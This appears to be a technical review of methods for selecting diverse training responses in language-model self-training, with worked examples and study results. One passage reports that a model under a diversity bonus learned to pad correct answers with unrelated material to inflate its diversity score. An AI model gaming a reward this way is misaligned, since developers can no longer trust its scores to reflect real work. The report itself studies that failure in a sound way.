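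In the exact theory, an unchanged pass/fail filter removes all failures in the first round, so repeating it has no effect. Zhou and colleagues' model was still far from that point, because it failed more than 90% of the time at first and each round gave it only a limited number of new examples. The kept games covered 48 of the 111 training tasks in the first round, 77 in the second and 101 in the third, so later rounds added tasks that the model had previously failed. The examples had also improved. When the researchers used the same number of examples as in the first round but took them from a later model, 22.4% of test attempts started, compared with 13.6% for the first round's examples.

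The check did not rank the games that started, so it did not inherently favor the best-scoring design. Reference games also made up at least 37% of the data in every round, which limited how far the model could move from them. Wu and colleagues also checked final answers exactly, but they added no reference solutions after the first round and continued training from the latest model. Their models also began with higher success rates on several tasks, so they had less room to improve. No experiment has tested these differences one at a time over several rounds.

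The two studies also differ in that Wu and colleagues measured the variety of responses directly, while Zhou and colleagues counted how many tasks the model could solve. That count reached its maximum in the second round, so it could not show any later loss of variety. Three rounds are also too few to rule out the plateau that other researchers saw after four or five. An exact check does not guarantee continued gains either. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Strozzi (2026) in which self-training with such a check only made the model better at what it could already do.

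## How are diverse responses selected, and what does that teach the model?

The purest form of diverse selection keeps one passing response per approach. In the running example, A, B, D and E then each make up 25% of the training data, even though the model used E only 3% of the time.

This target has an entropy of 1.39 nats, the maximum for four approaches, compared with 1.00 for the pass/fail filter. It also diverges much more from the original model than the filter does, by 0.68 nats compared with 0.16. A model that always uses A diverges by 0.69 nats, so spreading a model evenly over its correct approaches takes about as large a change as limiting it to A.

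### A scale from random to uniform

Many selection rules fall between random choice and equal shares. One way to place them is to weight each passing approach by its original probability raised to a power λ:

q(i) ∝ m₀(i)^λ.

| Power λ | A | B | D | E | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random choice among passes) | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 1.26 |
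| 0 (equal shares) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 |

Applying the power to individual responses instead of approaches works badly. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) tests this on pools of 400 text continuations. With a power of 0.82, the weights became so uneven that a typical pool was equivalent to fewer than two equally weighted responses. Long texts differ enormously in probability, so even a mild power gives nearly all the weight to the least likely text in the pool. Practical methods therefore group similar responses or measure the distances between them.

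#### What the pool allows

Suppose a developer has many similar prompts and keeps one passing response for each approach found in each pool. E appears in only 39% of pools of 16, so pools of that size can't produce equal shares. The last column gives the power that would produce the same ratio of A to E.

| Pool size | A | B | D | E | Equivalent power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
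| 16 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| 64 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Unlimited | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Pools of four give a result closer to random choice than to equal shares. With pools of 16, E reaches 13%, about half the rule's target.

*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* also reports an experiment with ambiguous database questions, in which the pool again limited coverage more than selection did. A model wrote 200 queries for each question, and these covered at most 42% of the valid readings on average. Diverse selection of three queries recovered just over half of the readings in the pool. Enlarging the pool may not help much, since independent samples are often surface variations of one strategy, according to *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026), which proposes more varied ways to generate them.

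### Removing near-duplicates

The simplest algorithm goes through the pool in some order and keeps a response only if it differs enough from every response already kept. The threshold for "enough" determines the target. If only exact copies count as duplicates, the algorithm keeps almost every long response and the target stays close to the filtered distribution. If rewordings also count as duplicates, it keeps one response per approach. An even looser threshold starts to treat distinct approaches as duplicates.

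The original RFT compared responses by their lists of equations, so it did not need to choose a threshold. This works for grade-school mathematics, but few other tasks have responses that are so easy to compare.

The order of the responses also matters, because the selection keeps the first version of each approach and rejects later ones. Sorting the pool by reward-model score beforehand keeps the highest-scoring version of each approach, while the approaches' shares remain equal.

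### One response per cluster

Most other methods need a numerical measure of how much responses differ. They usually get this from an embedding model, a neural network that turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions.

K-means is a standard way to cluster these vectors. It places K centres, assigns each response to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its responses, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters settle. The developer then keeps one response from each cluster, such as the one with the highest probability under the model. If each cluster corresponds to a different approach, the approaches get equal shares of the kept responses. However, K-means is designed to reduce the total squared distance between responses and their centres. In a pool with eight As and one D, splitting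 the As into two clusters can reduce that total more than giving the D its own cluster.

Developers who want more than one response per cluster have to decide how many to take from each. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (Zhang, Wu and Li, 2026) gives each cluster a quota proportional to its size, with a minimum of one response. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (Arabelly, Nemade and colleagues, 2025) selects prompts rather than responses and divides the budget as evenly as possible among task categories.

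The two allocations have very different effects. Imagine 1,000 passing responses to similar prompts, with one cluster per approach and room for 100 in the training set:

| Quota | A | B | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to cluster size | 59 | 29 | 8 | 4 |
| Equal | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Proportional quotas keep each cluster's share the same as it was among the filtered responses, so any added variety would have to come from which A and B responses the developer keeps. If a cluster contains more than one approach, choosing well within it can still change the mix of approaches.

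### Farthest-point selection

To choose within a cluster, Zhang and colleagues start with the response closest to the cluster's average. They then repeatedly add the candidate whose nearest kept response is farthest away:

next response = the candidate i with the largest value of min d(i, j), over kept responses j,

where d is the distance between two vectors. This is a greedy approximation to the k-center problem, which asks for the k points that minimise the greatest distance from any candidate to its nearest kept point.

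How often an approach appears does not affect diverse selection, so fifty nearly identical responses count for no more than one. When the approaches are well separated, diverse selection keeps one response from each before it keeps a second from any.

K-center selection also readily picks errors. For example, the responses might lie on a line, with eight As at 0, four Bs at 1, one D at 2, and at 10 a garbled response that reached the right answer by luck. Starting from an A, the algorithm picks the garbled response next, then D, then a B. A developer who keeps only two responses would train the model on an A and the garbled response. Arabelly and colleagues note this weakness, that k-center selection often chooses remote, isolated examples.

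They also describe an alternative called facility location, which chooses the set that maximises

Σ (similarity of candidate i to its most similar kept response), over all candidates i.

Suppose similarity is 1 within an approach and 0 between approaches. Keeping an A then adds 8 to the total, a B adds 4, and D and the garbled response add 1 each. The rule picks A and B first, so a single outlier is no longer picked early. But D and the garbled response tie, even though the reward model scored D highest. Separating a valuable rare approach from a rare mistake requires some evidence of quality, which distances alone do not provide.

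### Determinant-based selection

Determinants measure the variety of a whole set of responses at once. Each response has a vector of length 1, and the entries of a matrix L are the dot products between pairs of vectors. The determinant of L is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. It is large when the vectors point in different directions and zero when any of them is a combination of the others.

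For two responses with similarity s, the matrix has 1 in both diagonal positions and s in the other two, so

det L = 1 × 1 − s × s = 1 − s².

Two responses that reword approach A might have a similarity of 0.95, while a response using approach D might have a similarity of 0.3 to the first. The similarity matrix for the two A responses has a determinant of 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, while the matrix for the first A response and the D response has a determinant of 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. A determinantal point process (DPP) samples sets with probability proportional to their determinants, so it would pick the A and D pair about nine times as often as the two A responses.

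A greedy algorithm can look for a single high-determinant set instead. At each step, it adds the candidate with the largest component perpendicular to all the vectors already kept, because adding a vector multiplies the determinant by the squared length of that component. This differs from farthest-point selection when a response blends two approaches. If the kept vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the blend (0.71, 0.71) is 0.77 away from each, so it counts as fairly new under the farthest-point rule. But its perpendicular component is zero, so adding it would make the determinant zero.

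Finding the best set exactly is intractable for large pools. For K responses, the greedy algorithm guarantees a determinant within a factor of (K!)² of the best, which is about 13 trillion for ten responses. This guarantee is very weak, but the algorithm is fast. In *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models*, it took 13 milliseconds on a pool of 400 that had taken about 20 seconds to sample. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, did worse than K-means on both variety and likelihood when asked to choose ten diverse, high-quality texts from the same 40.

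#### The target for random draws

For a DPP with a fixed set size, the size determines the position on the scale from random to uniform. Suppose that responses using the same approach have identical vectors and that different approaches are perpendicular. A set with a repeated approach then has zero probability, and any other set has a probability proportional to the product of its approaches' shares of the pool. With a large pool of passing responses, this gives:

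| Responses per set | A | B | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If a developer keeps only two responses per prompt, the training target is closer to the pass/fail filter's than to equal shares for each approach. No set of five responses is valid in this idealised case, because there are only four approaches. With real embeddings, the fifth response would be a variation on one of the four, chosen for whatever small differences the embedding model detects.

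#### A pool of 40, 40 and 10

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, illustrate the difference from uniform choice with 90 vectors in three dimensions. Forty point roughly along the x-axis, 40 along the y-axis and only ten along the z-axis. Choosing uniformly from the pool gives the z direction 11% of the weight. The determinant-based alternative finds the weights w that maximise

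log det(Σ wᵢ φᵢ φᵢᵀ),

where φᵢ is the i-th vector and the weights sum to one. Statisticians call this D-optimal design and use it to choose experiments that estimate several unknown quantities precisely.

Apart from a little noise in the vectors, the matrix is diagonal. Its entries are the total weights on the three directions, a, b and c, so its determinant is a·b·c. Because the weights sum to one, this product is largest when each is a third, which gives 0.037, compared with 0.022 for uniform choice. Each of the ten z vectors then gets four times the weight of an x or y vector.

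The example also includes rewards that depend on different directions. Working them out without the noise gives these averages:

| Reward depends on | Uniform choice | Determinant-based weights |
|---|---|---|
| x only | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| y only | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| z only | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| All three equally | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Selecting by determinant triples the reward in the worst case but lowers it by a quarter in the two common cases. It makes no difference if all three directions matter equally. This kind of selection is therefore most useful to a developer who does not know which approach future prompts will need.

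### Adding quality to difference

Applied to all five approaches in the running example, equal shares would raise C, the wrong one, from 15% to 20%. A developer can prevent this by checking the responses first and selecting for variety among those that pass. Another option is to build quality into the determinant by multiplying each vector by the square root of a quality weight κ. For a set S,

det L = (product of κ over S) × (determinant of the unit-length vectors).

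In the two-response example, the second A would be a better choice than D to pair with the first A only if its quality weight were more than nine times D's.

The selection depends heavily on κ. In *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models*, κ is the model's own probability for the response, raised to an adjustable power. This favours fluent text but also common approaches, so the selection moves back towards the original mix. Chen and colleagues base κ partly on a reward model's score. If approaches are perpendicular and κ depends only on the score, the best pair in the running example is one D and one E, which is the same as taking the highest-scoring responses without repeating an approach.

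Selecting for diversity with almost no weight on quality can keep many wrong answers. In an experiment with grade-school mathematics problems, an average of 68.2% of ten ordinarily sampled responses were correct, compared with 50.2% of ten that greedy determinant selection picked from a pool of 100. The chance that at least one of the ten was correct fell only from 92.5% to 91.5%, so the diverse set would be almost as useful for finding a single right answer. But fine-tuning on all ten would mean that about half the training responses were wrong.

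Checking responses first does not fully solve the problem, because diverse selection magnifies the check's mistakes. Suppose the check accepts every correct response and wrongly accepts 5% of Cs. Under an ordinary pass/fail filter, C makes up 0.9% of the data. Keeping one response per approach raises this to 3.6% with pools of 16 and 9.0% with pools of 64, since a single accepted C counts as an approach. A larger pool helps E in the same way, so the developer needs a stricter check as the pool grows.

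#### When the model can exploit the measure

Chen and colleagues add a multiple of the determinant's logarithm to the ordinary reward in reinforcement learning. When the ordinary reward depended only on the final answer, the model learned to solve the problem correctly and then append unrelated material, such as a second mathematics question, which made its responses look different from one another without affecting the answer. Scoring the entire response with a reward model stopped this. Multiplying the diversity bonus by the response's similarity to the prompt did not, because the model switched to padding that was superficially related to the prompt.

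A fixed pool may already contain padded responses, even though it cannot adapt in this way. A check of only the final answer would pass them, and a distance-based rule would then tend to select them.

Too strong a bonus can greatly lower the reward. The researchers add the identity matrix to L before taking the determinant, which keeps the logarithm from becoming very negative. When they added only a tenth of the identity matrix, the responses to general instructions became much more varied in wording, but the average reward fell from 6.56 to 3.44. At half the bonus strength, the same change lowered it only from 6.47 to 6.04.

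### What counts as different

#### Average distance

Averaging the distances between pairs of responses is simpler than computing a determinant, but the average can be high even when the responses form only a few widely separated clusters. Suppose four vectors point north, south, east and west, and the distance between two vectors is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The average distance over the six pairs is 1.33. It is also 1.33 for two vectors pointing north and two pointing south, although they cover only two directions. The determinant with the identity matrix added is 9 for the set with four directions and 5 for the set with two.

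Chen and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained three models to recommend a city to visit and asked each one 100 times. The model trained on reward alone named Tokyo 97 times. The model trained with average distance as the bonus named New Orleans 48 times, Asheville 37 times, and two other cities the rest of the time. The model trained with the determinant named 11 cities, though 45 of its answers were Budapest. Measured by entropy, the models' answers were as varied as an even choice among about 1.1, 3.0 and 4.6 cities, respectively.

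#### Wording and method

Which differences count also depends on the embedding model. It may place two solutions far apart because they word the same method differently, or close together even though they differ in one crucial step. In *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models*, a small embedding model blurred structural differences between mathematics solutions that a larger one detected. The researchers suggest first testing an embedding model on pairs of edited texts to see whether it detects the differences that matter for the task. Zhang and colleagues instead compare solutions by their sequences of reasoning steps, although the resulting distances can also reflect wording.

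Variety in wording may be useful for training. *From Macro to Micro* (2025) compares three ways of controlling the diversity of fine-tuning data, based on clusters of meaning, tags for the components of a text, and individual tokens. Increasing diversity improved the trained models in all three cases, but the token-level diversity of responses correlated most strongly with performance and gave the best result at its maximum. Token-level variety may work partly because it accompanies other differences, but the result is still evidence that high-level variety is not the only useful kind.

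#### Length

Many common measures of diversity favour short texts. The type–token ratio, for example, divides the number of distinct words by the total number of words. Longer texts repeat words such as "the" and "and" more often, so their ratio is lower even when their content is just as varied.

*Diverse, not Short* (Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues, 2025) applied an existing method, Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), to short stories written by language models. DivPO pairs responses and trains the model to prefer the more diverse one in each pair. The preferred stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones, so a model could satisfy the training objective partly by writing less.

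To fix this, the researchers kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most five words and whose preferred story was both more diverse and of higher quality than the rejected one. This reduced the average length difference to about one word, but it left just over 3,000 of the original 200,000 pairs for the model with the fewest. The trained models still wrote longer stories than before, and the researchers suspect this was because long pairs were overrepresented.

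For evaluation, they proposed comparing each text only with others of the same length. They recorded the diversity scores of 800,000 stories, sorted them by word count, and divided the scores at each length into ten equal bands. A new story's score is the band it falls into for its length. A single correction for brevity would not work for every measure, because some favour long texts. One of these is divergent semantic integration, which averages the distances in meaning between a text's words.

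The measures also correlate less with one another than you might expect, given that all are called "diversity". Deshpande and colleagues looked for a substitute that takes less compute than an entropy measure based on the model's own probabilities. The best they found, the type–token ratio, had a correlation of only 0.20 with entropy. Two developers who both select for "diversity" could therefore keep largely different responses from the same pool.

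### DIVE: removing outliers, then selecting greedily

Qin, Liu and Liu (2025), in *DIVE*, combined several of these steps in a method for repeated training on mathematics problems. They first fine-tuned Mistral-7B on reference solutions. In each of up to six rounds, the method then worked as follows:

1. The latest model wrote 10 or 50 solutions per problem, and these joined the solutions from all earlier rounds.
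2. A check of the final answer divided them into correct and incorrect ones.
3. An algorithm called Isolation Forest removed extreme outliers, using embeddings of the solutions. It splits the data repeatedly at random points and flags items that end up alone after only a few splits.
4. Greedy selection started from a random solution and kept adding whichever one most increased the diversity of the list, up to five.
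5. The model trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions with direct preference optimisation, plus an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the correct ones.

The researchers added the third step because selecting for diversity alone had lowered accuracy in early tests, and they suspected that it was picking poor-quality outliers. Their published comparisons do not separate this step from the greedy selection, so its own contribution is unknown. The step could also remove good solutions, because an approach as rare as E would appear only once or twice in a pool of 50 and could be flagged as an outlier.

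The table compares DIVE with the same training without diverse selection or solutions from earlier rounds. Both use 50 new solutions per problem in each round. The variety scores are for correct solutions, and each column shows results from the most accurate of the six rounds.

| | GSM8K, ordinary | GSM8K, DIVE | MATH, ordinary | MATH, DIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording | 0.309 | 0.448 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
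| Variety of meaning | 0.106 | 0.152 | 0.228 | 0.273 |
| pass@1 | 71.8% | 72.2% | 18.6% | 19.4% |
| pass@50 | 97.5% | 97.2% | 60.6% | 58.6% |

Variety rose by 13% to 45%, with little change in first-attempt accuracy. Some of this improvement is unsurprising, because the method chose its training data using the same kinds of variety measures. But variety also rose on measures not used for selection, including the number of distinct chains of equations in GSM8K solutions, so the model had learned more than new wording.

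The added variety did not clearly help the model solve more problems. On MATH, pass@50 rose from 58.0% to 61.0% with 10 new solutions per round, but fell by two points with 50. DIVE also trains the model to make varied wrong solutions less likely, so these results do not show what ordinary fine-tuning on the selected correct solutions would do.

Enlarging the pool without diverse selection made the model's solutions less varied. When the number of new solutions per problem rose from 10 to 50, the wording score on GSM8K fell from 0.345 to 0.309 under ordinary training, whereas with DIVE it rose from 0.397 to 0.448. In a larger pool, more problems have both a correct and an incorrect solution, so the ordinary method may have trained on more pairs and reduced the variety further.

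Keeping old solutions also worked better than sampling more new ones. Qin and colleagues compared two pools that both grew from 10 to 60 solutions per problem over six rounds. One pool kept its old solutions and added ten new ones each round, while the other was replaced each round with fresh samples from the latest model. Models trained on the accumulated pool produced more varied solutions, and that pool required 60 samples per problem in total, compared with 210 for the other. This fits the theory of drift, in which keeping old data preserves variety.

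## Does selecting for diversity produce better models?

Diverse selection made Qin and colleagues' models more varied but did not clearly help them solve more problems. Later experiments report larger gains, mostly on hard problems and when the model gets several attempts. The size of the gain depends heavily on what diverse selection is compared with, because a random subset of a large pool already contains much of the pool's variety.

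Early evidence did not separate the effect of variety from that of the amount of data. Yuan and colleagues' original RFT added solutions with new lists of equations, and accuracy rose, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this also made the training set larger. They also describe a later experiment in which Ju and colleagues (2025) kept the number of examples fixed but used divergent solutions to fewer problems. This gave an advantage that lasted through subsequent reinforcement learning. However, Ju and colleagues' method runs a language model on every candidate, which takes a lot of compute for a pool of millions.

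### Describing a solution by its route

Zhang and colleagues, who combine clustering with farthest-point selection, wanted a cheaper measure of difference. They describe each solution by its route, meaning the sequence of reasoning steps from problem to answer. A program converts the route into a list of numbers called a fingerprint, without using a language model:

1. It splits the reasoning into steps at blank lines, linking words and sentence boundaries. Fixed rules give each step one of ten types, such as setup, computation, verification, backtracking or conclusion.
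2. It counts how often each type follows each other type, and arranges the steps in a tree. An exploration step opens a branch, a verification step hangs off the current step without extending the path, and a backtracking step returns to an earlier point.
3. It records the frequencies, transitions, tree shape, lengths and other features. For the largest datasets this gives 1,738 numbers.
4. It rescales each number by its average and spread in the pool, then multiplies the list by a fixed random matrix. This shortens the list to 96 numbers while roughly preserving the distances between solutions.

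The fingerprint captures the shape of the reasoning better than its content. A proof by induction and a proof by contradiction could look alike if both set up the problem, make a few deductions and conclude. Two solutions that use the same algebra would look different if one included two extra checks. Solutions can therefore be farther apart without using more distinct approaches. In one comparison, solutions to the same prompt were 2.3 times as far apart in the diverse set as in the similar one, yet the two sets used almost the same number of reasoning patterns per prompt (32 and 31).

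For one mathematics benchmark, OMEGA, the fingerprint also includes a label for the strategy, such as modular arithmetic or generating functions, so it comes closer to measuring approaches.

### Diverse and similar sets from one pool

The researchers selected two sets of equal size from the same pool of correct solutions. The diverse set contained solutions with widely spread fingerprints, while the similar set contained the solutions closest to the average fingerprint. They fine-tuned a copy of the same model on each set, gave both copies the same GRPO training, and tested them at the same step.

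Their main experiment used RLVE, a collection of puzzle generators with adjustable difficulty and programs that check the answers. They fine-tuned OLMo3-7B on 50,000 solutions from 64 types of puzzle, at difficulties 1 to 5. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 384 types at difficulties up to 10, and tested it at difficulties up to 15.

On the 321 types of puzzle missing from the fine-tuning data, the model fine-tuned on the diverse set scored 16.9 points higher on pass@8. The choice of fine-tuning data therefore still mattered after both models had received the same reinforcement learning. Both had practised these types during that training, so the result does not show transfer to entirely new puzzles. When longer responses were allowed, the diverse model solved 1,133 test questions that the other missed in eight attempts, and missed 53 that the other solved. These figures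 imply that the diverse model solved about 2,300 of the 5,682 questions and the other about 1,220.

The diverse set also led to a higher pass@64 on OMEGA (45.4% compared with 39.4%) and on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban (53.6% compared with 31.4%).

Several models had written the RLVE solutions, so diverse selection might have helped only because it drew on more of them. In a further experiment, a single model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, wrote every candidate. The researchers selected 10,000, 25,000 or 50,000 correct solutions and trained Qwen3-4B-Base on them. Diverse selection still led after reinforcement learning, by 3.4 to 6.2 points of average pass@8 across ten mathematics competitions, so its advantage doesn't require a mixture of teachers.

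These comparisons do not isolate the effect of varying the solutions to each prompt. Both rules choose from the whole pool, so they can change which prompts appear. In one pair of 50,000-solution sets, 5,910 prompts had at least two solutions in the diverse set, compared with 10,482 in the similar set. Each condition had only one training run, which matters more for a gain of three points than for one of 17. Most importantly, the similar set is deliberately narrow, and few developers would choose it.

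### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues suggest that diverse data helps because it gives reinforcement learning more prompts to learn from. With pass/fail rewards, GRPO learns only from mixed groups, which contain both passes and failures. If a model succeeds with probability p on each of G independent attempts, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

Models with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in how often they produce mixed groups, which contain both correct and incorrect responses. If a model solves each of two problems half the time, 99% of its groups of eight responses will be mixed. A model that always solves one problem and never solves the other has the same average accuracy, but none of its groups will be mixed.

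Before reinforcement learning, the researchers sampled eight responses from each model to each of 64 mathematics prompts. The model trained on diverse solutions gave both correct and incorrect responses on 54.7% of prompts, compared with 46.9% for the model trained on similar solutions and 51.6% for the model they both started from. The diverse model's average accuracy was slightly lower than that of the model trained on similar solutions.

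With only 64 prompts, these percentages correspond to 35, 30 and 33 prompts. A difference of five prompts is weak evidence, although the researchers saw the same pattern on RLVE questions. They have not shown that the mixed groups caused the later gains. They note that a causal test would equalise the number of mixed groups during training and check whether the advantage disappeared.

### Random selection as a baseline

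Random selection is a stronger baseline than a deliberately similar set. Suppose ten solutions in a pool take an unusual route. A developer who keeps 100,000 solutions at random from a pool of 456,000, about the size of the OpenThoughts3 dataset, has a 92% chance of including at least one of the ten. If the developer keeps the same number from the 1.35 million eligible solutions in Nemotron-Cascade 2, the chance is 54%. Diverse selection therefore has more room to improve on random selection when the developer keeps a smaller fraction of the pool.

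Zhang and colleagues made this comparison on those two datasets and a third, INTELLECT-3. Their method groups solutions into as many as 40,000 clusters and keeps at least one from each, so it always keeps a solution that is alone in its cluster. Random selection from Nemotron-Cascade 2 would have a 7% chance of keeping that solution.

After fine-tuning and 64 steps of reinforcement learning, diverse selection had a higher average score than random selection on all three datasets, at both pass@1 and pass@8. It also outperformed methods that measured difference by wording, by embeddings or by an approximation to each solution's training gradient. The relative gains over all these methods, including random selection, ranged from 1.2% to 10.8%. If the other method scored 50%, that would be a gain of 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points.

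The gap between diverse and similar sets was larger, at 4.9 to 18.5 points of average accuracy in mathematics. The researchers measured it earlier in reinforcement learning and on a somewhat different set of tests, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, much of the gap seems to arise because the similar set is worse than a random one.

Rare routes alone do not explain the advantage over random selection. On OpenThoughts3, farthest-point selection on the same fingerprints without clusters did worse than the clustered version, even though it favours unusual solutions more strongly, perhaps because it picked too many outliers.

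Diverse selection did not help on every benchmark. With INTELLECT-3, the model trained on diverse solutions solved 1.75% of the puzzles in the Enigmata benchmark within four attempts, compared with 6.00% for the model trained on similar solutions. Models trained on diverse solutions also scored lower on IFBench, a test of following instructions, by 0.6 points with OpenThoughts3 and 1.0 with INTELLECT-3. The solutions selected from INTELLECT-3 covered mathematics, code and science, so variety in those subjects may not help with puzzles.

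Zhang and colleagues cite *Chasing Random: Instruction Selection Strategies Fail to Generalize* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) for their random baseline. That paper is about choosing instructions, but its warning is also relevant to choosing responses. Zhang and colleagues' comparison with random selection covers three datasets, one student model and one training run per condition, so it doesn't show how far the advantage generalises.

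#### Combining top-scored and random examples

A developer can also keep some random examples alongside the highest-scoring ones. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2025) selects training examples for a particular task this way. The method briefly fine-tunes a model on a small sample from the task, then scores each candidate example by how much its loss changes. One version keeps only the top scorers, but the version in the main results fills half the places at random to increase diversity.

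Jain and colleagues report that their method had a lower test loss than competing selection methods in most cases. They tuned the learning rate for random selection, which gave that baseline an advantage. However, they selected whole examples rather than several responses to one prompt, and they measured loss rather than success over repeated attempts.

The running example shows why such a mixture could preserve variety. If half the data comes from random passing responses and half from best-of-16 winners, it is about 38% D, 29% A, 24% B and 8% E. Its entropy is 1.27 nats, compared with 1.00 for the random half alone and 0.84 for the winners alone. The mixture is more varied because the random half is mostly A and B, while the winners are mostly D. This benefit would shrink if the reward model gave the highest scores to the approach that was already most common.

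### Making the pool more varied

A selection rule can only keep approaches that are in the pool, so researchers have also changed how they generate candidates, for example by using several teachers. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on twelve solutions per puzzle, written either by one model or by twelve. After reinforcement learning, pass@64 on 125 Enigmata problems was 28.0% with one teacher and 35.2% with twelve. Without any fine-tuning it was 12.8%.

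The number of teachers is only a rough measure of variety, because adding teachers also changes who the teachers are. In another experiment, two teachers gave better results than five, averaged over four mathematics tests. Pass@1 was 30.4% with two and 21.5% with five, and pass@64 was 59.0% with two and 55.3% with five.

#### Asking for approaches first

*Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* gets varied solutions from a single model by first having it propose several approaches to a problem. The model either lists the approaches with estimated probabilities (verbalized sampling) or draws up a tree of decisions and picks different paths through it (GROOT). It then receives each approach as a hidden instruction and writes a full solution. The researchers discard solutions that mention the instruction and train the model to produce the rest from the original prompt alone.

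This changes the target distribution before any selection takes place. If the model proposes approaches c₁ to cₙ and writes one solution for each, the average target after a pass/fail filter is

q(y) ∝ v(y) · Σ m(y | x, cᵢ),

where v(y) marks passing responses, as before, and the sum runs over the proposed approaches. Every proposal gets one attempt, however rarely the model would have chosen it unprompted. In the running example, independent sampling takes 33 attempts on average to produce an E. If the model thinks of E when asked for a list, it takes one.

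The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 1,833 competitive-programming problems that it had solved at most twice in 64 independent attempts. Four independent samples per problem solved 42 of the problems at least once, or 60 at a higher temperature, while four GROOT samples solved 155. The researchers estimate that independent sampling would need about 26 samples per problem to match GROOT, assuming that the number of solved problems grows linearly up to the 379 solved with 64 samples. Growth usually slows as samples are added, and a power law through 60 solved problems at four samples and 379 at 64 gives an estimate of about 17.

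The table shows results on similarly hard problems from two other benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and OJBench. The last column gives results for models trained only on responses that failed the tests.

| Source of training data | Correct examples | pass@1 | pass@64 | pass@64, incorrect only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.2 | 5.2 | – |
| 4 independent samples | 44 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
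| 64 independent samples, temperature 1.5 | 1,080 | 0.3 | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| 4 samples, GROOT | 220 | 1.4 | 15.5 | 12.8 |
| 4 samples, verbalized sampling | 194 | 1.8 | 17.5 | 14.8 |

At equal sampling budgets, the varied methods produced more correct examples, from more problems. The extra examples and wider coverage cannot explain the whole gain. The model trained on 1,080 correct examples from independent sampling did much worse, even though those examples covered more than twice as many problems as GROOT's.

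More surprisingly, fine-tuning on varied incorrect responses gave more than twice the pass@64 of fine-tuning on independent incorrect ones, even though the incorrect-only sets were probably similar in size. Each method produced about 7,300 responses, four per problem, and almost all of them were wrong. A failed attempt may still demonstrate a useful approach, since a program can fail its tests because of one bug or because it runs too slowly. Within each varied method, correct responses still gave better results than incorrect ones, with far fewer examples.

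#### What the comparison leaves open

The experiment changes how the model generates candidates, so it doesn't show that selecting diverse responses from an ordinary pool would give the same result. Working from a plan may also change a solution in ways unrelated to variety, such as making the model commit to an algorithm early. A control in which the model writes all four solutions from one proposed plan would help separate the effect of planning from that of variety.

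The choice of problems also favours the new methods. The researchers selected problems on which independent sampling from the original model nearly always failed, which left other ways of sampling more room to improve. The gain was smaller on the full versions of the two benchmarks. Pass@64 rose from 34.3% to 40.9% with GROOT and 42.0% with verbalized sampling, while pass@1 fell by about one percentage point.

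For Qwen, the advantage remained after reinforcement learning. On the hard problems, the GROOT model reached a pass@64 of 18.0% and the verbalized-sampling model reached 16.0%, compared with 10.9% for the model trained on four independent samples. The verbalized-sampling model had scored 17.5% before reinforcement learning.

The result was weaker for a second model, Nemotron3-Nano-4B. Before reinforcement learning, the two varied methods reached a pass@64 of 19.9% and 20.8%, compared with 8.8% for independent sampling. Afterwards, pass@64 was 31.0% for GROOT, 33.6% for verbalized sampling and 33.3% for independent sampling. The main remaining benefit was faster training, as the verbalized-sampling model reached a validation pass@8 of 40% in 28 steps and the independently sampled one took 64. Reinforcement learning can therefore make up for less varied fine-tuning data, at least for some models.

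The method also helped with a task that has no pass/fail check. Models planned the next passage of a novel, and a plan counted as good if it lowered the original model's perplexity on the real passage by at least 15%. With 32 attempts, the model trained on verbalized-sampling data found a good plan for 4.08% of passages, compared with 2.08% for the model trained on independently sampled data and 1.97% for the original model.

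### Keeping several responses for each prompt

Sampling a varied pool of responses helps little if the developer keeps only one of them. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) found this in *MusaCoder* when they trained models to write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics processors. In early experiments, they kept only the best verified program for each prompt. After fine-tuning, the entropy of the model's output fell to about a tenth of its previous level.

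They then changed the rule to keep more variety. They cluster the correct programs for each prompt by features such as code structure, memory use and how each program divides work among threads. They keep four to eight representatives per prompt and pick one at random in each pass through the data. Over many passes, the target becomes an even mix of the representatives. The number of passes limits how much of this variety the model trains on, since three passes would cover at most three representatives per prompt.

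The original rule kept only one response per prompt and favoured the best-performing program, and either the limit or the preference could have caused the fall in entropy. Keeping one correct program at random would have tested the effect of the limit alone. Cheng and colleagues changed the rule because they planned to use reinforcement learning afterwards, and a model that repeats one template has few alternatives to explore.

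### When diversity helped

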